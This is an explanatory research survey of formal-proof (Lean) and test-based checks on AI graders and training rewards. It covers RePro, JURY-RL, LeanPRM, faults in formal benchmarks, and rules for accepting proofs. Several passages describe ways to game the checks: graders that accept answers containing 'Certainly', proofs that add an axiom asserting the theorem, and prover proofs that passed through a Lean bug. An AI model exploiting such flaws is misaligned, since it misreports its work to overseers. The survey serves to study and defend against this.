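1. A language model translates the problem and the proposed answer into a formal statement. Lean confirms that the statement is well formed, which does not show that it is true.
2. A prover, usually another language model, searches for a proof.
3. Lean's kernel, the small program that has the final say on every proof, checks the result.

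Suppose that some children share 12 candies and each gets 4. How many children are there? If a model answers 3, the statement and its proof could look like this:

```
theorem children (n : ℕ) (h : n * 4 = 12) : n = 3 := by
  omega
```

The first line introduces a whole number `n`, assumes that `n` children with 4 candies each use up 12 candies, and gives `n = 3` as the statement to prove. The second line calls `omega`, a routine for whole-number arithmetic, which builds a proof for the kernel to check. If the model had answered 6, the prover would find no proof of `n = 6`, but it could prove `n ≠ 6` from the same assumption.

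| Result of the search | Label for the answer, if the translation is faithful |
|---|---|
| A proof that the answer is right | Correct |
| A proof that the answer is wrong | Wrong |
| Neither | None |

In the last case, the answer may still be right. The prover may have been too weak or run out of time, or the translation may be wrong. If the translator had left out the assumption about the candies, the statement would claim that every whole number is 3. Neither that claim nor the claim that no whole number is 3 can be proved, so a correct answer would remain undecided.

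Many systems never search for a proof that the answer is wrong. They leave every wrong answer undecided unless the translation is faulty, along with every correct answer they fail to prove.

### Why the undecided answers are probably harder

A difficult problem usually needs a longer proof and is harder to translate, so a prover is more likely to fail on it. RePro, which rewrites published benchmark problems because models may have memorized the originals, provides some evidence. A rewritten problem needs a new answer, and Zhou and colleagues keep the problem only if they have a proof of that answer.

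In RePro, one model rewrites the problem and discards versions that are ambiguous or impossible. A second model translates the problem into Lean, and a language model then compares the translation with the problem three times. If any comparison finds a mismatch, RePro rejects the translation. A third model tries up to three times to write a proof. If Lean accepts one, a language model copies the answer from the proof and checks that it is the quantity the problem asks for.

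This produced a usable problem for 88.31% of the originals from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but only 59.16% from MATH, a set of competition problems. With one proof attempt instead of three, the success rate on MATH was 50.17%. Within MATH, the rate generally fell as the difficulty level rose. Zhou and colleagues left out two harder benchmarks because the success rate on them was so low, and they attribute the low rate to the limits of current provers.

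Zhou and colleagues report that all the problems they kept were clear, solvable and correctly answered. They also report that human reviewers agreed with the automatic verdicts on a sample of 2,400 rewritten problems from RePro and three other methods. The perfect score for correctness is partly true by definition, since they count an answer as correct only if it has a checked proof. The other methods, which don't require proofs, gave wrong answers to about 13% to 20% of their rewritten MATH problems.

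Two of these methods, Auto-Dataset and ITD, show how different the discarded problems are. Auto-Dataset was right on 80.0% of all its MATH problems and on 86.9% of those for which RePro had succeeded. If both figures describe the same rewrites, it was right on only about 70% of the rest. For ITD, the same calculation gives 87.7% where RePro succeeded and about 72% where it failed. (The GSM8K figures do not allow this calculation. They would require more than 100% of the remaining answers to be right, so they cannot all describe the same rewrites.)

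An error rate measured only on decided answers can therefore be badly wrong. Suppose a grader has accepted 600 answers to easy problems, 5% of them wrong, and 400 answers to hard problems, 25% of them wrong. The true error rate is 13%. If proofs settle 90% of the easy answers and 30% of the hard ones, regardless of whether the answers are right, the auditor will find 57 wrong answers among 660, or 8.6%. Counting every undecided answer as wrong would give 39.7%.

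*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that abstains when too many candidate answers remain unresolved. Abstaining can keep the error rate low among the answers the system selects, but it selects fewer of them.

### Voting for an answer, then trying to prove it

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses proofs to train models on problems without an answer key. The model writes eight responses to a problem, and the system tries to prove only the most common answer, because trying to prove every different answer would take too much computation. If the proof succeeds, every response with that answer earns a reward.

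Chen and colleagues compared this check with a model judge on their training problems.

| Check | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | 84.5% | 88.0% |
| Model judge | 75.9% | 96.1% |

The proofs were more precise than the judge, but 15.5% of the answers they supported were still wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute these errors to the steps before the proof, such as translation, rather than to Lean's logic. The search found no proof for 12% of the correct answers.

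Chen and colleagues tried several rules for assigning training rewards when the search fails, and measured average scores on nine benchmarks.

| Reward when there is no proof | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the most common answer anyway | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Reward a random answer | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| Reward nothing | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Share rewards among the less common answers (ResZero) | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
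| For comparison, training with the answer key | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

For two of the three models, treating an unproved answer as correct was much worse than giving no reward. ResZero did best, although there is no evidence that any of the less common answers is right. If five responses give answer A, two give B and one gives C, ResZero scores each B at about +0.11, C at −0.20 and each A at just below zero. The scores add up to zero, and the model can still learn from them without being rewarded for an unproved majority answer.

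### Two proved answers to one question

If a problem has only one answer but Lean accepts proofs of two different answers to its formal statement, the translation must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the candy problem. A faulty translation drops the condition that each child gets 4 candies and requires only that the answer divide 12. Lean then accepts both 3, because 12 = 3 × 4, and 6, because 12 = 6 × 2.

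Their system translates the problem once and leaves a blank for the answer. A prover receives this template with all the candidate answers, writes a single proof, and lists the answers that the proof should support. Lean checks the proof for the first two answers on the list. During training, the prover earned the highest reward for a proof that worked for two or more answers, which taught it to expose faulty templates. Handling the candidates together matched the accuracy of proving each one separately, but used 16,400 tokens of prover output per problem instead of 104,700.

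The prover may also propose its own answer, but only if all the candidates are integers or decimals. Without this limit, it could answer "find all real *x* such that *x*² = 4" with "the set of all *x* such that *x*² = 4". Lean would accept the proof, even though the answer only repeats the question.

Across several experiments, the test flagged 225 templates, or 6.1% of those written by three open translation models. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra review them. Both models labeled 187 unfaithful and 17 faithful, but relabeled the 17 as unfaithful when told that Lean had accepted two answers. The test apparently caught mistakes that both models missed when given only the templates.

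The 6.1% is a lower bound, because a bad translation may allow only one answer and so go uncounted. If the translator had written that each child gets 3 candies instead of 4, Lean would accept only 4 as the number of children. In the main experiment, 46% of the templates had at least one proved answer and 5.4% were flagged, so at least 12% of the templates that produced a proof were faulty. Harder problems led to fewer proofs, and a larger share of the templates that did produce one were faulty, so a proof of a hard problem's answer may be a less trustworthy label.

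### What a failed check means

When the task is to prove a theorem, there is no final answer to match, so a grader has to judge the argument. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used the proof assistant Lean to label individual steps of proofs written in ordinary language, in order to train a smaller model to check proofs. PRM800K, an earlier collection of step labels, needed about 800,000 human judgements.

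The researchers started with about 17,800 theorems that already had formal statements, so nobody had to translate the problems. For each theorem, Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a proof in numbered steps, each with a sentence of ordinary mathematics and a matching piece of Lean code. The model could not see Lean's output, because it might then have repaired its mistakes, which the researchers wanted to collect.

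Lean then checked the code. If the code failed, the first failure pointed to one step. For example, step 8 in a proof of an inequality claims an algebraic identity with the wrong coefficient on one term, so Lean cannot verify it. Steps 1 to 7 count as correct, and step 8 and all later steps count as incorrect.

Lean can also reject a step whose mathematics is sound, because the code has a typing error or applies a theorem in the wrong form. A second model call therefore classified each failure and, if it found only a syntax error, tried once to repair the code. When the whole proof passed, this call checked that the sentences matched the code.

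Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested the labels by giving 100 proofs to Claude Opus 5, which did not see the labels and returned 99 usable verdicts. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labeled correct. Of the 47 labeled incorrect, it found no error in 20, or 43%. Passed checks were therefore far more reliable than failed ones. They also look more reliable than in JURY-RL, where precision was 84.5%, probably because the theorems came with formal statements, though the two studies also judged correctness differently.

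A second blind review covered 30 rejected steps from each of six categories. The first four categories are failures of the formal code, and the last two are supposed to be mathematical errors.

| Reason for the first failure | Share of proofs labeled incorrect | Steps that the reviewer judged sound |
|---|---|---|
| A substitution in the wrong direction | 2.7% | 28 of 30 |
| A theorem whose formal conditions did not hold | 9.2% | 26 of 30 |
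| Other failures of the code | 9.5% | 26 of 30 |
| An automatic routine that could not finish the step | 13.4% | 23 of 30 |
| An unjustified assumption | 21.3% | 13 of 30 |
| An invalid bound in an inequality | 11.3% | 13 of 30 |

The researchers removed every proof whose first failure was on the formal side, which cut the collection from 13,007 proofs to 10,634. Of these, 6,370 are labeled correct and 4,264 incorrect.

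The filter left a good deal of noise. In the two mathematical categories reviewed, 26 of 60 steps marked as errors were apparently sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of these failed for formal reasons that the second model call misclassified as mathematical errors. If the same share held for all 4,264 proofs, about 1,850 would have a sound step marked as their first error. But the other four mathematical categories were not reviewed, and the reviewer may have missed errors.

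One example shows how hard these judgements are. The theorem is that any 1,985 different whole numbers with no prime factor above 25 include four whose product is a fourth power. Only nine primes can appear, so the numbers fall into 2⁹ = 512 groups according to which primes occur an odd number of times. The product of two numbers from the same group is a square. Step 5 is the claim that such pairs can be removed one after another until at most 512 numbers remain. It is labelled as the first error because the argument is not carried out in detail, but the claim is true, since any 513 numbers include two from the same group. In step 6, the pairs are counted by the square roots of their products, although two pairs can share a root, as 1 × 36 and 4 × 9 do. That looks like the first real gap in the prose, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected there.

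The labels were still good enough to train on. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to check proofs written in ordinary language. They trained one on the Lean labels and the other on the human labels in PRM800K, using the same method and number of updates. Each benchmark in the table has its own measure, and a perfect score is 100.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM | Claude Opus 5 |
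|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 80.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 81.0 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.5 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 47.6 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 81.8 |

LeanPRM-Bench is weak evidence because its 200 proofs were labelled the same way as the training data. Four commercial models all disagreed with its labels on the same 26 proofs. The four external benchmarks are more convincing, and the model trained on Lean labels beat the one trained on human labels on three of them. It barely improved on ProcessBench. The researchers suspect this is because ProcessBench does not count a missing justification as an error if the solution is still valid, whereas their labelling method does, but they have not tested this.

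The practical gain was smaller. When the model trained on Lean labels had to pick one of 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, it chose a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the model trained on PRM800K and 32.4% for a random choice. Some of its advantage over the PRM800K model may come from training on proofs at all, rather than from the Lean labels, because PRM800K consists of solutions to problems with short final answers. Training another copy on the same proofs with labels from a model judge would separate the two effects, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not run that comparison.

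## What a checked proof does not guarantee

Lean's kernel certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, given the axioms the proof uses. It cannot certify that the formal statement means the same thing as the informal problem. LeanPRM avoided translation by starting from theorems that already had formal statements, but published formal statements contain errors too.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five benchmarks of Lean problems: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. They examined the process from the informal problem to the reported score and found that faults can enter before and after the kernel checks a proof.

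| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Someone writes the informal problem | The problem is false, ambiguous or incomplete |
| A person or model translates it into Lean | The formal statement is easier, harder or impossible to prove, or is about something else |
| Lean checks the prover's proof | The proof relies on an extra axiom, or a bug keeps it from reaching the kernel |
| The grader adds up the results | Impossible problems count as failures, and different papers use different versions of the benchmark |

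The English statement of a ProverBench problem about integer solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* contains an error. It gives the general solution as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)^*n*, with *u* = *y* − 2*x*, but *x* and *u* should be swapped, so even a perfect formal translation would be false.

### Three faults in formal statements

A translation can leave out a hypothesis. One CombiBench problem starts with 997 points in a plane and colours the midpoint of every pair red. The task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early formal version did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 coincide, there is only one red point, so the statement is false and cannot be proved. That version also counted each point as its own midpoint, so restoring the missing hypothesis alone would have left a problem slightly easier than the original.

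Ammanamanchi and colleagues' first example of this fault is a linear algebra exercise from ProofNet whose Lean version omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. They conclude that the theorem no longer has to hold, but it does. The proof needs only a complement to a subspace, and every subspace has one in any dimension, given the axiom of choice, which Lean's library assumes. The formal statement is just more general than the exercise. So experts can misjudge a few lines of Lean even when they are looking for errors.

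Hypotheses can also contradict one another. Another CombiBench problem concerns an endless word in the letters *a* and *b* that repeats with minimal period *N*. The translator expressed "minimal" by requiring that no number below *N* be a period. But shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero counts as a period in Lean, and no word can satisfy the hypotheses. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a prover can derive the theorem in a few lines without using any facts about words, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof. Excluding only positive periods below *N* fixes the statement. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, describe a case where researchers showcased a model's proof of a shortlisted olympiad problem in a paper without noticing that the formal statement included a false claim, from which the proof derived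 a contradiction.

The third fault comes from Lean's arithmetic. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. In one problem, *P* = *t*² − 12*t* + 180 on day *t*, and the task is to find which day from 1 to 6 gives *P* = 160. The answer is day 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The formal version declares *t* to be a natural number, so 4 − 24 becomes 0 and *P* becomes 180. Day 2 is then no longer a solution, although the formula looks the same. Declaring *t* to be an integer fixes this. Lean's library also defines any number divided by zero, and the square root of any negative number, as 0.

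### What the automatic checkers count

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for such faults. When one of them finds a subtraction *a* − *b* between natural numbers, it tries to prove from the theorem's hypotheses that *b* is no larger than *a*. It reports a finding only if that attempt fails. Similar checkers cover division, square roots and logarithms. Three others look for more serious faults:

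- One tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, in search of a counterexample.
- One tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses.
- One looks for added axioms and unfinished proofs.

The checkers produced 4,833 findings in 13 versions of the five benchmarks, which contain about 10,000 problems in total. Of these findings, 398 came with a machine-checked certificate, such as a counterexample. (One passage of the paper gives 399.)

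Dividing either number by 10,000 would not give an error rate. Most findings are only warnings that a checker failed to prove an operation safe. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues labeled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand, 13 were false alarms. One statement can also produce several findings, and ProverBench has 370 for 325 problems. The 13 versions overlap heavily, since seven are versions of miniF2F, and two of those seven contain the same statements divided differently. Half of the certified issues (199) are axioms in ProverBench. An axiom lets the prover assume an unproved fact, which is a serious weakness in a test but does not show that the problem's statement is false.

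The counts also leave out many errors. A checker cannot detect that a translator dropped half the question, because it never compares the Lean code with the informal problem.

### Errors in miniF2F and their effect on scores

For *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) read all 488 problems in the miniF2F benchmark and found errors in about 40% of the formal statements, though few of these statements were false. They counted a statement as having an error if it could not be proved, used the wrong Lean function, omitted part of the problem, or made the problem easier by adding assumptions or changing the goal.

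A clear case of the last kind is a contest problem that asks for the maximum of an expression. The answer is 112, but the formal statement requires only a proof that the expression never exceeds 112, not that it reaches 112. The statement would therefore also be true with 1,000 in place of 112.

Other cases depend on a strict standard. The formal version of one equation with three fractions included the assumptions that their denominators are not zero. Ospanov and colleagues removed these assumptions because contestants were not given them and the proof does not need them. But a contestant would take them for granted, since the equation makes no sense without them.

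The table shows how corrections affected the results of Goedel Prover V2, the strongest of the five provers tested. The table combines the benchmark's test and validation halves.

| Fault in the original statement | Statements | Solved before correction | Solved after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible to prove | 16 | 0 | 9 |
| Simplified | 88 | 75 | 68 |
| Excessively simplified | 81 | 73 | 55 |

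If the groups do not overlap, they contain 185 statements, or 38% of the benchmark, and more than 90% of these were too easy. After they were corrected, the prover solved nine problems it had previously failed, but failed 25 it had previously solved. Its score on the test half fell from 82.0% to 74.2%. The three groups explain only about 50% of its total loss across both halves of the benchmark, so the rest must come from other changes to the statements or from chance.

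Ammanamanchi and colleagues also found that correcting faulty statements can raise or lower provers' scores. Two small provers had failed to prove any of 20 statements with certified faults. After the team corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Scores fell, however, on a corrected edition of ProofNet that restores missing content. An overall score can therefore look about right when impossible problems and easy ones offset each other.

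Corrected benchmarks may need checking too. Ospanov and colleagues report that every theorem in miniF2F-v2 has a formal proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues nevertheless report that their checkers found eight certified issues in each of its two versions, including three counterexamples. A statement cannot have both a valid proof and a genuine counterexample, so one of these reports must be wrong unless the two teams examined different files.

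### Testing whether a statement is faithful

An expert who knows both the mathematics and Lean can compare the formal statement with the informal one. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one person prepare each formal statement and another review it for *LEAN-GAP*, their collection of 430 graduate algebra exercises. They found this the most time-consuming part of the project. Errors can still get through if both people overlook the same detail, such as the type of a variable.

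Checking that the code compiles is much faster, but it establishes only that the statement is well formed. When Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5 a single attempt at each of the textbook's 1,966 exercises, it produced at least one statement that compiled for 44.1% of them. Codex, which could read Lean's error messages and try again, did so for 95.5%. A model judge rated 45.1% of GPT-5's files and 51.2% of Codex's as faithful. Retrying more than doubled the share that compiled, but apparently did much less for the meaning. (Lee and colleagues did not calibrate the judge against experts, so the comparison is more useful than the percentages themselves.)

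Another test is to obtain two translations and try to prove them equivalent. This can confirm that two very different pieces of Lean code express the same claim, but two translations with the same mistake will also pass. Any two true statements can pass too, because they are logically equivalent and a prover can show this by proving each one separately. For example, if an expression never exceeds 112, that statement would pass as equivalent to the statement that it never exceeds 1,000. A useful test therefore has to restrict the prover to steps that turn one statement into the other. Failure to find a proof doesn't show that the translations differ, and Yousefzadeh and Cao consider the automatic versions of this test far from reliable.

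A third method is to translate the Lean code back into English and compare the result with the original problem. Herald is a model that translates problems into Lean. Herald's developers used one model to translate its output back and another to judge the match, and reported 97% accuracy on miniF2F. Yousefzadeh and Cao reproduced that figure with the same method, but a Lean expert judged only 67% of the translations correct.

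Ospanov and colleagues, who share an author with that paper, report that Herald had 128 attempts at each problem, which gave the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly approved only 3% of bad translations, and its errors were independent, it would approve at least one of 128 bad translations 98% of the time. With a single attempt per problem, the judge's figure for the test half was 49.6%, lower than the human figure of 55.3%. The human reviewers also read only the first translation that compiled, so some problems they marked as failures may have had a correct translation among the later attempts. The gap between 97% and 67% therefore comes partly from repeated sampling, and does not mean that the judge approves 30% of bad translations.

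Translating the Lean statement back can also hide the fault. The formula for *P* would come back as "*t*² − 12*t* + 180", as in the original problem, unless the model doing the translation mentioned that subtraction stops at zero.

A model judge can instead compare the Lean code with the problem directly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried this on 92 problems, asking about six kinds of error in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. GPT-5.2 found 91%, and 24% of the errors it reported were real. Newer models may do better. Judges with these rates can direct experts to suspicious statements, but someone still has to check most of the reported errors.

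The last test is to try to prove the statement false. Ospanov and colleagues did this for a problem about cube roots by formally proving a counterexample. Lean's general power function gives the cube root of −8 as 1 instead of −2, because its definition serves a broader theory of powers. A negative number can therefore satisfy the formal hypothesis but not the conclusion. Such a proof leaves no doubt that the formal statement is false, but the mistake may be in the original problem rather than the translation.

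This test cannot detect statements that are true but too easy, which were by far the most common fault in miniF2F. It also cannot detect contradictory hypotheses, because they make the theorem true. To detect those, the prover has to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone.

A suspiciously short proof can reveal that a formal statement is too easy, as can proofs of two different answers to one question, like those in the previous section. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a case from the open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle, an automated prover, solved the formal version of Problem 124, which was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

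### Deciding when to accept a proof

Even if the statement is faithful, a grader has to confirm that the kernel checked a complete proof of that exact statement. There are three main safeguards:

1. The grader keeps the statement fixed. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, take only the proof from a model's response and attach it to the benchmark's own statement. The model therefore cannot replace the theorem with an easier one.
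2. The grader allows only approved axioms. Lean's library relies on three standard ones. Without this rule, a submission could add an axiom that asserts the theorem and then cite it.
3. A separate program checks the finished proof again, which guards against a bug in one version of the kernel.

Klingner and colleagues also reject any response that contains `sorry` or `admit`, commands that let an unfinished proof compile. Searching for these words helps, but a proof can depend on an unproved claim without containing either. Lean's `#print axioms` command is a better check because it lists every axiom a theorem depends on. It also reveals the use of `native_decide`, which relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Compiler bugs have made it possible to "prove" false statements with `native_decide`.

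The Lean community has released comparator, a tool for judging submitted proofs. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, it permits only a conservative set of axioms and rejects risky commands such as `native_decide`. They consider it an important step but not a complete solution. It cannot check whether the formal statement matches the informal problem.

A bug in older versions of Lean shows why a grader should not rely on the absence of error messages. The command `apply?` searches the library for a theorem that might finish a proof. It could fill a gap with a hidden placeholder, which normally triggers a warning. In some proofs, a second error made Lean stop before it issued the warning or sent the theorem to the kernel. Lean then reported no errors, and a grader could count the problem as solved even though the kernel had never checked the proof.

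At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug. One was for a miniF2F problem and two were for Putnam competition problems. Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0. In earlier versions, a grader that asked Lean to list the theorem's axioms would probably have caught it, because Lean had no finished theorem to list them for.

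### Formal proofs of new results

New research may have no answer key and few people able to check the argument, so a formal proof can save a lot of work. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to long-standing problems, including two posed by Erdős. A model produced the arguments, and OpenAI's staff helped write the manuscripts and formalize the proofs. The company takes responsibility for their correctness.

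Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no `sorry` and concluded that every step was "fully verified". The absence of `sorry` rules out one kind of gap, but it does not rule out added axioms or show that the theorems match the published claims. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the release also lists the formal version of each of 12 main results and the axioms each one uses, and it describes a recheck with an independent kernel and comparator. Someone who trusts those checks can read the 12 formal statements and the definitions behind them instead of a 249-page manuscript. The release listed its review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not yet begun.

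If a Lean proof passes a recheck with only standard axioms, the formal theorem is proved. A reader still has to confirm that it matches the claim in the manuscript. This can be harder for research than for a contest problem, because research often uses concepts that Lean's library does not yet define. If the formalization supplies its own definition and gets it wrong, the theorem may look right but be nearly trivial. Readers also have to judge whether the result is new and important, since the kernel checks neither.

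## What changes when the stronger tests become the training reward

A gold reference that can audit a grader can also replace it in training. Stronger tests should improve the model because they would stop rewarding wrong programs that the old tests accepted, but the experiments only partly support this. Extra tests made almost no difference on short Python tasks, though they seem to have helped considerably in one large experiment on repository tasks.

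Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model makes a group of attempts at each task, often eight, and GRPO compares each attempt's score of 1 or 0 with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. The two that passed score 0.75 above it and become more likely, while the other six score 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. A grading error can therefore stop the model from learning from a task by making all the scores equal. It can also make wrong solutions more likely, for example when the only attempts that pass are wrong.

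### Extra tests for small Python tasks

Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open model, on the same 250 MBPP tasks, with the same random seeds and amount of computation. One copy's reward came from the original tests and the other's from the extra tests in MBPP+. Zhang ran the comparison with five seeds, training for 400 steps each time, and registered the main analysis before the runs. Both copies then attempted 292 held-out tasks, which Zhang scored with the extra tests of MBPP+ and HumanEval+.

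The copies trained on the extra tests finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead. The upper 95% confidence bound on their lead is 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. However, the experiment could not reliably detect a true difference between 0.2 and 1.5 points. Training raised held-out scores by only about two points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that gain.

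The copies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than those trained on the stronger tests, with almost no corresponding gain on the held-out tasks. Anyone who judged progress by the reward would have overestimated these models.

Some of the extra reward was deserved. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that the extra tests rejected and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Most of the others failed because the stronger suite's tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task rules out, required one convention among several, or ran out of time or memory. The confirmed share was 68.84% under the first version of the audit's rules and fell as Zhang found more of these cases.

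A low-compute check before training predicted on which tasks wrong programs would be rewarded. Zhang drew 16 attempts per task from the untrained model and measured the share of attempts passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of programs rewarded during training that failed the extra tests. On the 77 tasks where the check had found a problem, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of these wrong rewards.

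Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models.

| Model | Correlation between the early check and later false positives | Share of those false positives confirmed as wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.80 | 47.57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.81 | 45.37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 62.78% |

Zhang audited the Llama programs least thoroughly, so the 62.78% figure may be too high. The average held-out difference stayed within the 1.5-point margin for all three models.

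The early check worked because the models made these mistakes even before training. For 9 of the 11 most persistent sources of false positives, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among untrained models' passing programs as among trained models'. The problem also didn't grow during training. The extra tests rejected 14.5% of the Qwen model's rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Runs of 800 steps with the other two models showed no growth, although a small rise could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

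GRPO partly explains this. When correct and wrong programs both pass, they earn the same reward, so training does not favour the wrong ones. All the passing programs were false positives in only 11.9% of the Qwen groups that had a passing program. The wrong programs also had little in common. The 55 confirmed false positives from the largest source were all different programs, and Zhang found no sign of tricks such as hard-coded answers.

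### Fairer tests and stricter tests for repository tasks

The SWE-Gym audit described earlier found tests that reject correct fixes and tests that accept wrong ones. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* reports what happened when its researchers used the audit's results in training. They built three sets of 512 tasks, matched for how often the untrained model solved them. The first contained original tasks, the second contained tasks that had passed the audit for unfair tests, and the third added new tests to the audited tasks to reject wrong patches. A fourth set applied a common shortcut to the original tasks by replacing those the model had never solved.

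They trained Qwen3.5-9B on each set with three seeds and measured the share of held-out tasks it solved.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks without the never-solved ones | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with added tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

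Training on audited tasks instead of original ones added 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. On each benchmark, the gains from individual runs overlap between the two training sets, but averaged across both benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired description, so the gain comes mainly from replacing unfair tasks.

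Dropping the never-solved tasks did not help because most of the unfair tasks among them were harmless. All attempts at these unfair tasks usually failed, which gave GRPO no training signal. They made up 11.1% of the groups in training on the original tasks, but only 0.9% of the groups with mixed scores. Unfair tasks that the model sometimes solved made up 19.5% of the groups with mixed scores, and filtering by the model's success rate does not remove them.

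In the pandas task where the test requires the developers' exact warning, for example, all eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the developers' sentence passed, while four others failed only because of their wording. GRPO then pushed the model towards that sentence, which has no value on any other task. When the researchers removed the unfair checks from 20 such tasks and regraded the failed attempts from two runs, 30% of those attempts passed.

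The audited set also gave the model more hard problems to learn from. Both sets contained the same number of never-solved tasks, but more of those in the audited set had attainable rewards. The experiment cannot separate this benefit from that of removing misleading rewards.

The added tests against wrong patches had no detectable effect. Scores changed by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, which is well within the variation between seeds. There are several likely reasons:

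- The tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks. In a sample of passing patches from training, they caught 25% of the wrong ones, and about half of the wrong patches were on tasks with no new tests.
- The model barely adapted to them. Its reward on the 143 tasks was about 13 points lower, but regrading the patches of models that had never trained on the new tests lowered their reward by nearly as much. In the two seeds compared, training on the new tests made the model only 0.4 and 1.8 points more likely to pass them.
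- Training was short. In 80 steps, the model went through its tasks two and a half times.
- The benchmarks use their own original tests, which also accept wrong patches. A model that had learned to write fewer such patches would not necessarily score higher.

### Random errors and errors that a model can exploit

Studies that add errors to a reliable grader help explain why false positives can do so little harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner et al., 2026) flipped verdicts at random while training a model to program. With 5% of correct programs rejected and 5% of wrong ones accepted, the model's best average score on unit tests was 0.892. With both rates at 15%, it was 0.899. With both at 50%, which makes the verdict random, it fell to 0.781, and much of that score presumably reflects what the model could already do. Most of these figures come from a single seed, so the small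 differences mean little.

The arithmetic of GRPO explains this tolerance. As in the first section, let *a* be the false positive rate and *b* the false negative rate. A correct attempt earns an average reward of 1 − *b*, and a wrong one earns *a*. The difference is

*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*.

Gupta and Joshi explain that subtracting the group average removes the reward that all attempts share, so random errors multiply the learning signal by *J*. For the first section's grader, with *a* at 20% and *b* at 5%, the signal is 75% as strong as it would be without errors. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) conclude that noise mostly slows learning if *J* is above zero, and that more training cannot help if *J* is zero or below. They also warn that false positives often do more damage than false negatives at the same *J*.

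A fixed test suite, however, makes systematic errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic grading errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they could always check the true answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which start at about 20% correct and reach about 90% with an accurate grader.

| Error added to the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
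|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting symbol | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects every answer written in English | A longer delay, then recovery |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to nearly zero |

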